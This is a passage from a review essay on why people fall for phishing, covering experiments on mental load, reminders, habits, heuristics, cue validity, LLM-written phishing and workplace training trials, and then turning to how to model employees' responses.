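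Interviews with 17 people can't show how large the budget is or how quickly it recovers. A modeller who uses the idea has to count the security demands on each person before the email arrives. Otherwise she can explain any missed check by saying the budget had run out.

*The boundedly rational employee* (Demjaha, Parkin and Pym, 2022) starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited time, knowledge and attention, and so settle for an option that is good enough. The sufficiency threshold applies this idea to a single judgement. According to Demjaha and colleagues, organisations still provide for security as if employees were fully rational economic agents, even when they use behavioural economics to promote particular behaviours. For example, a company might circulate a general policy and leave each employee to work out what it requires for each email.

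Demjaha and colleagues give the example of telling a genuine invoice from a fake one, which is a problem for some parts of an organisation, while others would not expect to receive invoices. If the advice is only "Check the sender", the finance team still has to decide what to compare the sender with, and when. Demjaha and colleagues want security managers to support workable choices, and they offer a four-stage plan for this (Capture, Adapt, Realign and Enable). The plan is a framework for managers, so the idea behind it still needs testing against other explanations of why people don't check.

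One test would be to show the worker convincing figures that fake invoices are common and tell her she will have to answer for any she pays, while leaving the check as awkward as before. If she weighs costs and benefits, she should check more often. If she settles for a good-enough routine, she may accept the figures and change nothing, because trusting requests in finance's name has worked so far. Putting a verified phone number beside the "approve" button should increase checking in both cases, so an experiment that made only that change couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

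## What complexity and mental load do

A phone number beside the "approve" button makes checking easy, but the worker still has to think of checking and have attention to spare. A complicated email can use up that attention, and so can her other tasks. McAlaney and Hills include the complexity of the situation in their list of three factors, which could mean the complexity of the email or the demands of her other tasks. It is clearer to use "complexity" for the message and the judgement it requires, and "mental load" for her other tasks.

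A task's complexity is separate from the mental load of the person doing it. An invoice covering four suppliers and two currencies is complex even if she has nothing else to do, and a one-line request to approve a single payment is simple even if she is keeping an order number in her head while she reads it.

### What makes a message hard to judge

A request's complexity is also separate from how well a forgery is hidden. The four-supplier invoice may come from an obviously wrong address, and the one-line request may be a perfect copy of a genuine one.

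Messages differ greatly in how many people they deceive. In their eye-tracking experiment, Zhuo and colleagues put the same four phishing emails into every participant's inbox. An email asking for credit card details deceived 30 per cent of participants, a fake document-sharing notice 70 per cent and a request for a university login 82 per cent. An email that appeared to come from a known sender and carried an attachment deceived 88 per cent. This spread shows that a study of busy readers has to give everyone equally difficult messages. It can't show what complexity does, because the emails made different requests, and people counted as victims of the last email if they opened the attachment, but of the others only if they submitted information.

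Complexity might even help a reader spot a fake. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Watson and colleagues in which people recognised cloned voices more easily in complex speech, such as tongue twisters, than in simple sentences. A forger who has to produce more has more chances to make a mistake. A fake invoice for four suppliers likewise gives the worker four sets of details to compare with her records.

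A reader can use the details in a complicated invoice only if she has the capacity to compare them, so complexity may help a reader who isn't busy but make a busy one more likely to trust the sender's name. A researcher could test this conjecture by putting the same errors into a simple and a complicated invoice and giving half the readers of each something else to remember.

### Too little capacity, or no thought of checking

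A busy worker may want to check whether an email is genuine but lack the working memory to do it. For example, she may be holding an eight-digit order number in her head as she switches from the accounts system to her inbox. She looks at the sender's address but can't also recall the correct one and compare the two, so she relies on the familiar name.

Alternatively, she may never think of checking. *Human Error in Information Security* (Williams, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2020) summarises Altmann and Trafton's memory-for-goals model, in which each goal has a level of activation. The level falls while a person is doing something else, until she needs extra time to recover the goal or forgets it altogether. Williams, Hodgetts and colleagues interviewed nine university employees who handled sensitive information. One had meant to remove a copied-in recipient from an email but was interrupted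 and forgot, and the email breached confidentiality. Deleting an address takes almost no mental capacity, so the error came from forgetting the intention rather than from the difficulty of the task.

Chaiken's rule for effort doesn't apply to a worker who never asks whether an email is genuine, because that worker has no sufficiency threshold for the question. A model therefore needs a step before the confidence gap to account for whether the worker asks the question at all.

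She may also remember the question but still put her work first. *The impact of attention and task performance* treats avoiding phishing and staying productive as goals that can conflict, and tests this idea in a field experiment with 357 people. A reminder can bring back a forgotten goal, but it gives her no reason to put that goal ahead of a payment her manager is waiting for.

### Eight digits and a reminder

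Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, based two online experiments on the memory-for-goals model. According to Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don't mix, new study shows*, 977 people took part, and their main task was a memory task, with spotting phishing second. LeadingAge Ohio's *Beware Phishing Scams* (2025) reports that participants held either two or eight digits in memory while they judged the emails. Those holding eight were less accurate.

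The university's article says that accuracy "plummeted", but the reported statistics suggest a small effect. *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025) gives a coefficient of −.124 for the effect of load on accuracy in the first experiment, with a p-value of .049, just below the usual cutoff. This is a news summary that its publisher prepared with generative AI tools, so the journal article is the safer source for exact values. If the coefficient is standardised and the groups were equal in size, the groups differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An average person holding eight digits in memory would then still do better than about 40 per cent of the people holding two. Hydari and colleagues cite this research to support their claim that multitasking and high memory load "severely" impair detection, but the coefficient does not support so strong a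 claim.

In the second experiment, participants read a short memo, and half then saw a reminder before opening the inbox. *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025) gives an example of such a reminder: "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts." The reminder improved performance (coefficient = .230, p < .001) and reduced the harm from the memory task.

A reminder doesn't free working memory, so this result suggests that some of the harm came from losing sight of the goal. Milena Head, one of the researchers, likewise says in an interview with Lawson (2025), in *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*, that reminders work by reactivating the goal of detecting phishing rather than by adding information.

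Other explanations are possible. Reminded participants may have moved effort from the digits to the emails, in which case they should have remembered fewer digits. The wording also told them that some messages might be fraudulent, which could have made them more suspicious of all emails, including genuine ones.

The reminder helped more with emails that offered a reward, such as a gift card, than with those that threatened a loss, such as a locked account. According to Head, this is because threats make people vigilant without any prompting. But her co-author Jinglu Jiang told Binghamton University that threatening messages "are hardest to detect, no matter what you do".

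Either account would explain why reminders helped less with threatening emails. Readers were already checking those emails if Head is right, or checking them and still failing if Jiang is right. An employer could limit reminders to reward emails under Head's account, but would need some other protection against threats under Jiang's. Comparing accuracy on threat and reward emails among people who saw no reminder would show which account is right.

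### Messages that interrupt a memory task

Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017), in *Press accept to update now*, studied pop-up messages that interrupted people's work. They showed 87 students strings of nine letters and numbers for nine seconds each, and asked them to write each string down shortly afterwards. On 9 of the 36 trials, a message urging the student to accept a security update appeared before they could write anything.

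Three of the messages looked genuine, three imitated a real source but contained a spelling error and an inaccurate web address, and three gave no details of the sender. Afterwards, the students saw the same nine messages in a questionnaire, with no memory task and no time limit. The table shows how often they accepted each kind of message.

| Message | During the memory task | In the questionnaire |
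|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 66% | 72% |
| Imitation with errors | 63% | 55% |
| No sender details | 56% | 27% |

Only the change in the last row was statistically significant. Most students accepted the imitations even when they had all the time they wanted, so the memory task could not lower detection much. It lowered detection more for problems that students usually noticed without the task. This suggests that mental load matters most for forgeries that readers can otherwise catch.

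The students noticed the missing sender to some extent. During the memory task they spent 6.0 seconds on messages without sender details, compared with about 5.4 on the others, and afterwards remembered slightly less of the string than after a genuine message. Some apparently doubted these messages, and the effort they spent on that doubt left less for the memory task.

Students who said they knew more about scam techniques accepted fewer imitations in the questionnaire (a correlation of −0.36). During the memory task, the correlation was only −0.15 and not significant. Perhaps busy people can't use what they know, though the researchers did not test whether the two correlations differed.

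The design exaggerates how much can be attributed to load. The questionnaire always came second, so the students had already seen every message. It also asked them to explain each decision, which encourages careful thought. And it asked whether they would "ordinarily" accept the message, so their answers had no consequences. Any of these differences could have lowered the acceptance rate without a change in load.

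### More trust without less skill

In the click-to-reveal study by Conway and colleagues, about half of the 87 participants had to remember a pattern while they judged each email. They had two seconds to view a grid of twelve cells, four of them blue, and reproduced it after giving their answer.

Remembering the pattern made people about 7 percentage points less accurate on phishing emails and about 9 points more accurate on legitimate ones. Conway and colleagues treat the first result as evidence that careful thought protects people from phishing. They found the second surprising, and suggest that people sometimes respond to a harder task by trying harder.

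A change in response bias explains both results more simply. Overall accuracy in the study was about 80 per cent for each kind of email. If we centre the two differences on that figure, discrimination (d′) is about 1.7 without the pattern and 1.8 with it. Response bias (c) moves from about −0.17, a slight leaning towards "phishing", to 0.14, a slight leaning towards "legitimate". These figures are rough because the regressions adjusted for other variables, but they suggest that the occupied readers were more trusting and no worse at telling the emails apart.

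The same shift could account for some of the phishing emails that Lu and colleagues' busier participants missed.

### Busy people with an inbox to clear

The experiments with digits and patterns required an answer to every email. In a 2024 experiment, *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues instead gave 26 students and staff an inbox to manage. Participants took over from a sick colleague who was organising an event, and used the emails to fill in a spreadsheet. Each person completed two 15-minute sessions, one with 15 emails and one with 30. Two of the emails in each session were phishing emails.

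The larger inbox did make people busier. They rated the work as more demanding, and wrist sensors recorded more of the brief skin changes that accompany stress. They spent an average of 11 seconds per email, compared with 21 in the quieter session, and left a larger share unopened. However, 8 people clicked on a phishing link or attachment in the busy session, compared with 12 in the quieter one, and the difference was not significant (p = .39).

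Zhuo and colleagues then compared phishing emails that seemed relevant to the event, because they mentioned a "report" or "document", with those that did not. In the quiet session, 11 people clicked on the relevant email and 5 on the irrelevant one. In the busy session, 8 clicked on the relevant email and none on the irrelevant one.

In their later paper with 115 participants, Zhuo and colleagues summarise this result by saying that people are more likely to interact with relevant phishing emails under high workload. But in the earlier study, fewer people clicked on the relevant email when they were busy (8) than when they had time (11). Relevance made a significant difference only in the busy session, because people had stopped clicking on irrelevant emails.

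The later experiment gave one group 20 emails and another 30, again in 15 minutes. All four phishing emails fitted the scenario and asked for something the participant could do, so they were harder to dismiss. The group with 30 emails fell for an average of 2.60 phishing emails, and the group with 20 fell for 2.79. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these results, runs from 0.54 fewer phishing emails per person in the busier group to 0.16 more. A large harmful effect of this workload is therefore unlikely. However, the skin measurements did not confirm that the busier group was under more strain, so the extra ten emails may not have been much of a burden.

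In both experiments, the busier participants had more emails to handle in the same time, so "workload" included time pressure, and any effect would have been hard to attribute to mental load alone.

### Puzzles and trains

In *Eye Tracking Study to Analyze Context Encoding During Phishing Decision Making*, Xu and Rajivan (2026) recorded the eye movements of 48 students, partly to improve models that predict decisions from remembered cases. Each student took on a fictional identity and decided what to do with 50 emails, without knowing the study was about phishing. The high-load group solved 20 puzzles and the low-load group solved 2, each of which involved counting mathematical symbols in a picture.

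The groups did not differ reliably in discrimination (p = .32) or response bias (p = .29). The abstract describes the puzzle solving as "concurrent", but according to the method section the students finished the puzzles before they saw any emails. If the method section is right, neither group had a second task while reading the emails, so the experiment tested the after-effects of mental work.

In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, Nasser and colleagues had fifty students sort emails on one screen while directing trains on another. The students had seven seconds to decide whether to switch each train to a different track. They began with two railway lines, then moved up to three and then four.

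Performance on the emails did not fall as the number of lines rose, and may have improved (p = .06). But every student did the easiest stage first, so practice could have hidden any harm from load. The experiment also had no condition without trains.

The researchers also measured the students' skill with cues, using tasks such as judging an email after seeing it for one second. They expected skilled students to cope better with load, because someone who recognises a cue at once has less to work out. The more skilled half scored higher on the emails, 0.54 against 0.46, but their advantage did not depend on the number of lines.

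It is unclear what those scores measure. The paper defines them as the number of phishing emails a student correctly identified divided by the number of all emails the student answered. Half of the emails were phishing, so a student who identified every one would score about 0.5, and a group average of 0.54 would be very unlikely. If the scores are instead the proportion of all emails that students judged correctly, both groups performed close to chance, which left little room for load to reduce their accuracy.

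### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | People | What kept them busy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 977 in two experiments | Eight digits or two, held in memory | Lower accuracy |
| Williams and colleagues | 87 | Nine characters, held in memory | More acceptance of messages without a sender |
| Conway and colleagues | 87 | A pattern, held in memory | More trust, similar discrimination |
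| Zhuo and colleagues | 26 | 30 emails in place of 15 | No significant change in clicks |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 115 | 30 emails in place of 20 | No increase in victims |
| Xu and Rajivan | 48 | 20 puzzles or 2, before the emails | No reliable effect |
| Nasser and colleagues | 50 | Trains on a second screen | No harm |

In the three experiments that found some harm, people had to keep something in memory while they made their decision, but in the other four they did not. The trains stayed visible on the screen, and a student could deal with one and then return to her email. The event organisers could also finish one email before opening the next. A second task therefore seems to do less harm when people don't have to remember part of it while reading. The seven experiments differ in many other respects, so they can only suggest this. Researchers should test it directly by giving people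 the same information either to remember or to keep on a note beside the screen.

Gohsen and colleagues found an apparent exception with cloned voices. They had 30 people judge whether recordings of newsreaders were real while doing a memory task, and found no general loss of accuracy. But the memory task only required people to compare each item with the one before it, which is much easier than holding eight digits in memory, so the strength of the load probably matters too.

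Strength can't account for all of the results. The 26 event organisers were clearly under strain in the busy session but did not click more. Xu and Rajivan's students also reported a higher load after 20 puzzles than after 2, but they gave the ratings before the first email, so the ratings describe the puzzles and don't measure how busy anyone was while reading.

Mental work could still affect security decisions after it ends if it leaves people tired. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, associates cognitive fatigue and decision fatigue with a higher likelihood of clicking on phishing links. In Xu and Rajivan's experiment, response bias rose from 0.79 in the first half of the emails to 0.90 in the second, meaning that students became slightly more trusting (p = .057). Tiredness, boredom or growing familiarity with the task may explain the change. Counting symbols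 in 20 pictures is also a poor approximation of a day's work.

Small samples explain some of the null results. If load lowers performance by a quarter of a standard deviation, as Lu and colleagues' coefficient suggests, a comparison of two groups needs about 500 people in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Xu and Rajivan, with 48 people, had roughly a one-in-seven chance, so their result is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as Lu and colleagues'. The experiment with 115 people is more informative because its confidence interval for the effect of a fuller inbox excludes all but a small harm.

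Busy people may also avoid some phishing emails by not getting to them. Suppose a relaxed reader opens every phishing email and clicks on 25 per cent of them, while a busy reader opens half and clicks on 40 per cent of those. The busy reader is more easily deceived by what she reads, but she clicks on only 20 per cent of the phishing emails she receives. Researchers who counted clicks per email sent would conclude that being busy protected her. Studies that use a realistic inbox should therefore report how many phishing emails people opened and how many of those they clicked on.

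This explanation fits the behaviour of the 26 event organisers, who left more emails unopened when they were busy. More than half said that at least three of the four phishing emails were irrelevant and that they had ignored them. It can't explain the results of Nasser and colleagues or of Xu and Rajivan, whose participants had to decide about each email before moving to the next.

An unopened email also stays in the inbox. Two of the event organisers said they would have gone back to some emails if they had more time. One participant finished the quiet session a few minutes early, returned to the less relevant mail and clicked on the phishing links.

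## Habits and rules of thumb: when a shortcut protects and when it harms

Someone with plenty of time can still click on a link without deciding to. The office worker has approved invoices several times a week for years, and seeing the "approve" button may now be enough to make her press it. This is a habit, a response that a familiar situation triggers because the person has repeated it so often. A habit produces an action without needing the kind of judgement that heuristic processing produces, such as "this came from finance, so it is genuine". Someone acting from habit hasn't chosen a strategy, unlike the motivated tactician.

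If the worker relies on the sender's name, news of an audit should raise her sufficiency threshold and lead her to check. If she presses the button out of habit, the audit may change nothing, because she never asks herself how sure she is. Moving the button or making her type the amount should do more to interrupt a habit, although neither gives her a new reason to doubt the email. An experiment that varied the audit and the button separately could show which shortcut she was taking.

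### Vishwanath's model of suspicion and habit

Arun Vishwanath, who led the 2011 study of urgency cues, later made habit part of a theory of phishing. He, Brynne Harrison and Yu Jie Ng set out the theory, which they call SCAM, in *Suspicion, cognition, and automaticity model of phishing susceptibility* (2016). Earlier researchers had mostly blamed poor thinking and tried to train people to detect fraud. Vishwanath and his colleagues argued that such training wears off because people soon return to their usual email habits.

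In SCAM, a person falls for a phishing email because she isn't suspicious enough of it. Her suspicion depends partly on her cyber-risk beliefs, or what she believes is safe online. *Blunting The Phishers Spear*, Vishwanath's slides for a security conference, gives examples such as whether a PDF is safer than a Word document. A worker who believes that PDF invoices are harmless has little reason to examine one, so she relies more on heuristics and less on systematic processing. Her suspicion then stays low because she misses oddities that systematic processing might have found.

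Habits lower suspicion independently of either kind of processing. They grow out of personality and work routines. Molinaro and Bolton (2018), in *Evaluating the applicability of the double system lens model*, also list "deficient self-regulation", meaning weak control over one's own use of email, among SCAM's factors. A worker who checks her inbox every few minutes handles messages as part of that routine, and nothing prompts her to question any one of them.

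An earlier study suggests that habit could matter a great deal. *Examining the Distinct Antecedents of E-Mail Habits* (Vishwanath, 2015) used a simulated phishing attack to compare the effects of email habits, systematic processing and heuristic processing. Systematic processing made people slightly less susceptible, but heuristic processing and email habits together made them four times as likely to become victims, which outweighed any benefit of systematic processing. The habits stemmed from two stable personality traits, conscientiousness and emotional stability, while processing depended on whether people felt they had enough information, much as the sufficiency principle implies.

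The fourfold figure covers heuristic processing and habits together, so it doesn't give the effect of habit alone. A modeller who wants to reuse it also has to determine whether it multiplies probability or odds. If someone has a 20 per cent chance of falling for the email, quadrupling the probability gives 80 per cent, while quadrupling the odds gives 50 per cent. Vishwanath compared people with different habits and did not change anyone's habits, so other differences, such as how much email they receive, could explain part of the result.

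SCAM's questionnaire may also miss the people whom the habit path is meant to explain. Molinaro and Bolton report that participants received it a week after the phishing email, and that only those who recalled the email answered the questions about suspicion, processing and habits. Someone who clicked out of habit is probably the least likely to remember doing so. A low suspicion score is ambiguous because it could come from a reader who considered whether the email was genuine and felt safe, or from one who never considered it.

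Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar (2024), in *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails*, avoided the week's delay by having 19 students think aloud as they handled a fictional student's inbox. They identified personal habits as one driver of the students' responses. In a pilot, the researchers had asked how legitimate each email seemed. That question made people decide first and look for reasons afterwards, so the main study asked how they felt about receiving the email. Even so, people who have to describe their reaction to each email can't be acting entirely automatically.

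If habits affect behaviour as SCAM proposes, telling people to think harder is the wrong remedy for many clicks. "Routines are powerful and hard to stop," Vishwanath says in the University at Buffalo's *Focusing on user habits key to preventing email phishing* (2015). His slides therefore propose a 40-question survey to identify people's weaknesses. Those with bad habits would get help changing them, and those with poor heuristics would learn better ones.

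### When ignoring information helps

Teaching people better heuristics makes sense only if heuristics can be good. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many are. Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues (2024) apply his argument to security in *Re-thinking Decision-Making in Cybersecurity*, drawing on *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009).

Experiments on judgement usually give people all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so there is a correct answer to calculate. Outside the laboratory, people have incomplete and unreliable information, and finding more takes time or money. Gigerenzer therefore judges a strategy by how well it performs in a particular environment, which he calls its ecological rationality. By that standard, a simple rule can do better than models that use all the available information. Czerlinski and colleagues compared the two approaches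 in 20 environments, from the fertility of fish to school dropout rates, and a simple rule was the most accurate.

It may seem odd that ignoring information could improve accuracy. The explanation comes from the way statisticians divide up the error of a prediction:

*expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise*

Bias is how far off a rule is on average. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it had been learned from a different set of past cases, and noise is what no rule can predict. Using more cues tends to lower bias but raise variance. Suppose a company has suffered six invoice frauds, five on a Friday and four in the name of a supplier from the same city. A rule that includes the day and the city will describe those six frauds well but may be useless against the seventh. The rule "Phone about any change of bank details" ignores both facts and is more likely to work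 next time.

Schaltegger and colleagues use this argument against the common advice that employees should suppress their heuristics and process every email systematically. Attackers change their methods almost weekly, so detailed rules go out of date. Like Herley, Schaltegger and colleagues object that checking every sender and link takes too much time. They want people to concentrate on the request, because a fraudster must at some point ask for information, a payment or a download. An employee could then save her careful reading for emails that ask for one of these.

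Using simple rules is a sensible way to spend limited attention, but the evidence for them comes mostly from settings without an opponent, such as predicting the fertility of fish. Schaltegger and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can learn which cues people rely on and adapt to them. Their article is a position paper, and they did not test a rule on phishing emails.

One proposed rule of thumb for security is a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. Medical staff use such trees to sort emergency patients, and in one study of hospital admissions a tree was faster and more accurate than a complex tool or doctors' intuition. In the security version, an employee who receives a request asks whether the action is open to the public or to a group such as employees, whether a superior has already approved it, whether administrative rules provide for it, and whether she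 can verify who is asking. She grants the request at the first "yes" and refuses it if every answer is "no".

The tree fails if the worker applies it literally to the fake invoice. Approving payments isn't open to the public, and no superior has approved this one, but the company has a procedure for approving invoices, so she answers "yes" to the question about rules and pays before she reaches the question about identity. To prevent this, she would have to verify the requester first whenever a request involves money. Schaltegger and colleagues offer the tree only as an illustration, and the fault is easy to fix, but it shows why organisations should test a simple rule against the attacks it is meant to stop.

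### Recognising cues and stopping to reflect

Experienced readers may already have accurate shortcuts that they couldn't write down as a decision tree. In *Errors, Irregularities, and Misdirection*, Ackerley, Morrison and colleagues (2022) measured how well 145 people recognised and used the cues that matter in phishing. They call this skill cue utilisation, and Nasser and colleagues had also measured it. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but those who check find that it costs 5.

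People who scored low on both cue skills and reflection were significantly worse at telling phishing from genuine emails than every other group. A high score on either measure made up for a low score on the other. People with good cue skills did well without being especially reflective, which is a problem for any account in which shortcuts cause errors and careful thought prevents them.

The pattern could also arise if the emails were fairly easy. Either strength would then be enough to get nearly all of them right, and having both could add nothing. A harder set of emails would show whether the two strengths substitute for each other.

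Ackerley and colleagues expected skilled, reflective people to decide quickly, as experts often do, but that group took significantly longer. Their theory may explain the delay. A reader first forms an impression from the cues she recognises, and reviews the email deliberately only if her suspicion passes a threshold. Someone who recognises more cues has more occasions to start a review, and someone reflective spends longer on it. Cue skill would then determine whether a reader asks if an email is genuine, which must happen before any confidence gap can arise.

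The participants named seven types of cue that they used, but which types they used was not significantly related to their skill. Skilled and unskilled readers may both look at the sender's address, for instance, but differ in whether they can see what is wrong with it. If so, giving unskilled readers a list of things to look at would do little to help them.

### How informative a misspelling is

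A shortcut is only as reliable as the cue it depends on. Molinaro and Bolton describe three rules that Downs and colleagues heard from email users in 2006: the email appears to be for me, it is normal to hear from companies I deal with, and reputable companies send emails. All three fit most genuine mail and any competent forgery, so they can't help users tell the two apart.

A cue is valid to the extent that it is more common in one kind of email than in the other. For a warning sign, a likelihood ratio expresses this:

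*likelihood ratio = share of phishing emails with the cue ÷ share of genuine emails with the cue*

The table uses invented figures for 10,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. It compares a period when 70 per cent of the phishing emails contain a misspelling with one when only 5 per cent do. In both periods, 2 per cent of the genuine emails contain a misspelling.

| | Most fakes have a misspelling | Few fakes have one |
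|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails with a misspelling | 70 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Genuine emails with a misspelling | 198 of 9,900 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 35 | 2.5 |
| Chance that a misspelt email is phishing | 26% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a correctly spelt email is phishing | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Before the reader checks the spelling, an email has a 1 per cent chance of being phishing. When most fakes contain a misspelling, finding one raises that chance to 26 per cent, and finding none lowers it to 0.3 per cent. When few fakes do, finding one raises it only to 2.5 per cent, and finding none barely changes it. A worker who treats correct spelling as a sign of safety had some reason to when most fakes contained misspellings, but now that few do, she would let 95 of every 100 fakes through.

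Genuine mail can change as well. If software corrects the spelling in most business email, and only 0.2 per cent of genuine messages still contain a mistake, the likelihood ratio rises back to 25. A misspelling is then again a good reason to look closer, although correct spelling would still be no reassurance.

Whether readers adjust to such changes is a separate question, and the lens model, a statistical method that Molinaro and Bolton brought to phishing, provides a way to answer it. The researcher uses the same cues in two regressions. One predicts which emails are phishing, and its weights show how valid each cue is. The other predicts which emails a particular reader calls phishing, and its weights show how much she relies on each cue. An equation connects the two:

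*rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)*

Here rₐ is the correlation between her judgements and the truth. Rₑ is how well the cues predict phishing, Rₛ is how consistently she applies her own weights, and G is how closely her weighting matches the valid one. C covers any agreement that the two regressions miss. With Rₑ at 0.8, Rₛ at 0.9, G at 0.9 and C at zero, her judgements correlate 0.65 with the truth. If fraudsters stop making spelling mistakes and she keeps relying on that cue, G might fall to 0.5. The correlation would then fall to 0.36, even if the other cues became informative enough to keep Rₑ at 0.8 and Rₛ stayed at 0.9.

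Molinaro and Bolton tried the method on ten students who each sorted 40 emails, half of them phishing, and found that both kinds of regression fitted well. Some of that fit is automatic, because eight random predictors, as many as the cues they used, would on average explain about a fifth of the variation in 40 judgements. A study that uses the lens model to follow a cue's decline would need more emails per reader, and should test its regressions on emails that it didn't use to estimate the weights.

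### Messages written by language models

Phishing now fits the right-hand column of the table better than it did, because language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write fluent text in any style. The review *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025) reports that phishing written by these models has fewer obvious spelling and grammar errors and is harder to tell from routine mail. It can also keep small imperfections that make it seem authentic. If such imperfections became common, a minor slip could reassure a reader who expects a machine to write perfectly.

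Readers' ratings are consistent with this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that a language model had tailored to individuals, using their public social media posts, with real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Readers rated the tailored emails as more realistic (an average of 4.17 against 3.77) and less suspicious. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because somebody had already recognised the collected emails as phishing and reported them.

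Judging by the same ratings, readers may now use personalisation and the sender's credibility in place of spelling. Among the 35 emails written by the language model, those with better personalisation aroused less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49), as did those with a more credible sender (−0.44). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails and in two of the ten least suspicious.

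That cue is losing its validity too. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, built a tool that researched its targets automatically and accurately profiled 88 per cent of them. They then sent emails to 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary scam emails, 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated emails and 56 per cent for automated emails that a person had helped with.

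With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 12 and 54 per cent is far too large to be chance. The tie between the experts and the machine is much less certain, because a true difference of 25 points in either direction would also fit these numbers. The experiment can't show how much spelling contributed, because the scam emails also differed from the others in relevance and personal detail.

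In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested automated, personalised phishing on 7,700 people, using only their email addresses to search for personal information. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, recommends that training include personalised attacks and that organisations assume in their planning that such attacks will compromise some accounts.

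The Walmart experiment raises doubts about how much the remaining cues help. Jacobs and colleagues put 26 different cues of five types into their simulated emails, and preliminary answers from the follow-up survey suggest that the type made no difference to clicking. Employees may have overlooked all five types equally or found them about equally useful.

The request is harder for a fraudster to leave out, because an email that asks for nothing and contains nothing to open can do little immediate harm. Plenty of genuine emails also ask for a payment or a login, so a request is weak evidence of fraud, but it works well as a rule for when to check.

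### What workplace training changes

Most organisations respond to phishing by training their staff, often with "embedded" training, which shows advice to employees who click on a link in a simulated phishing email. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, who saw only an error page if they clicked. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or specific to the email the employee had clicked on.

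The training groups clicked less, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. A notice about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of its recipients, and one about a change in holiday policy fooled 30.8 per cent. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

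The average understates the training's effect on those who received it, because only people who clicked saw any advice. Fewer than 10 per cent of the training groups clicked in the first month, so the rest were still untrained when the second email arrived. But an employer who buys this kind of training gets the average effect.

Few people who landed on a training page read it. Between 37 and 51 per cent of visits, depending on the kind of training, ended immediately, and more than three-quarters lasted less than a minute. People completed 24 per cent of the sessions, and they completed repeat sessions as often as first ones, so they had not simply grown tired of the material. A page that people close within seconds can hardly teach them a new way of reading email, let alone replace a habit of several years.

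People who had completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who had received one without completing it. Ho and colleagues think this at least partly reflects learning. They reason that if completers were simply more careful people, completing a static page should have shown a similar benefit, and it did not. But employees had to answer every question to complete an interactive session, and fewer did that than clicked through the static pages. The interactive completers may therefore have been unusually conscientious to begin with, which weakens the comparison.

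Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently staff had completed their mandatory annual security course and how often they clicked. This is unlikely to be because the course's benefits never faded, since earlier studies found that people's gains on security quizzes disappeared within months.

Other randomised trials that Ho and colleagues describe are no more encouraging. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff over three rounds of simulated phishing. In 2022, Lain and colleagues published a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees in which those who received training clicked more than those who did not. In 2024, Lain and colleagues found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked equally well. The training may therefore have helped by reminding staff that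 phishing exists, which would fit the earlier experiments on reminders and memory.

These trials don't support the claim that training changes how people process messages. They don't disprove it either, because clicks on simulated phishing emails can't show whether people are reading more closely or just being more cautious. A trial could settle this by also tracking responses to genuine emails and counting how often staff phone to verify a request before and after training.

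Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may do better to spend it on technical protection. A password manager, for example, fills in a login only on the website it belongs to, so it can protect both an employee who clicked out of habit and one who studied the email and misjudged it. It would not protect the worker with the fake invoice, who doesn't need to enter a password to send the money.

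## Turning the account into a model that predicts responses

A company choosing between a password manager, a training course and a lighter workload for its finance team needs to know how much each would change employees' behaviour. This requires a model that predicts how often people will respond to a given message.

### What to predict, and from what

The modeller first has to choose which outcome to predict, because how someone judges an email doesn't always match whether they click on it or report it. For the office worker, the model might predict whether she approves a fraudulent invoice and how often she holds up a genuine one. If the data come from a real inbox, the model also needs a stage for whether she opens the email.

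The inputs describe the message, the person and the situation. They include what the message requests and how normal its deadline is, the person's habits and knowledge, her time limit and mental load, and whether anyone will hold her responsible for a mistake. The modeller has to record all of them before the person responds.

The modeller must also decide whether people switch between modes or mix them. If they switch, they judge each email in a single mode, and the overall click rate is a weighted average of the click rates in each mode. If they mix, several modes contribute to the same judgement, as when a trusted name biases a careful reading in Chaiken's model.

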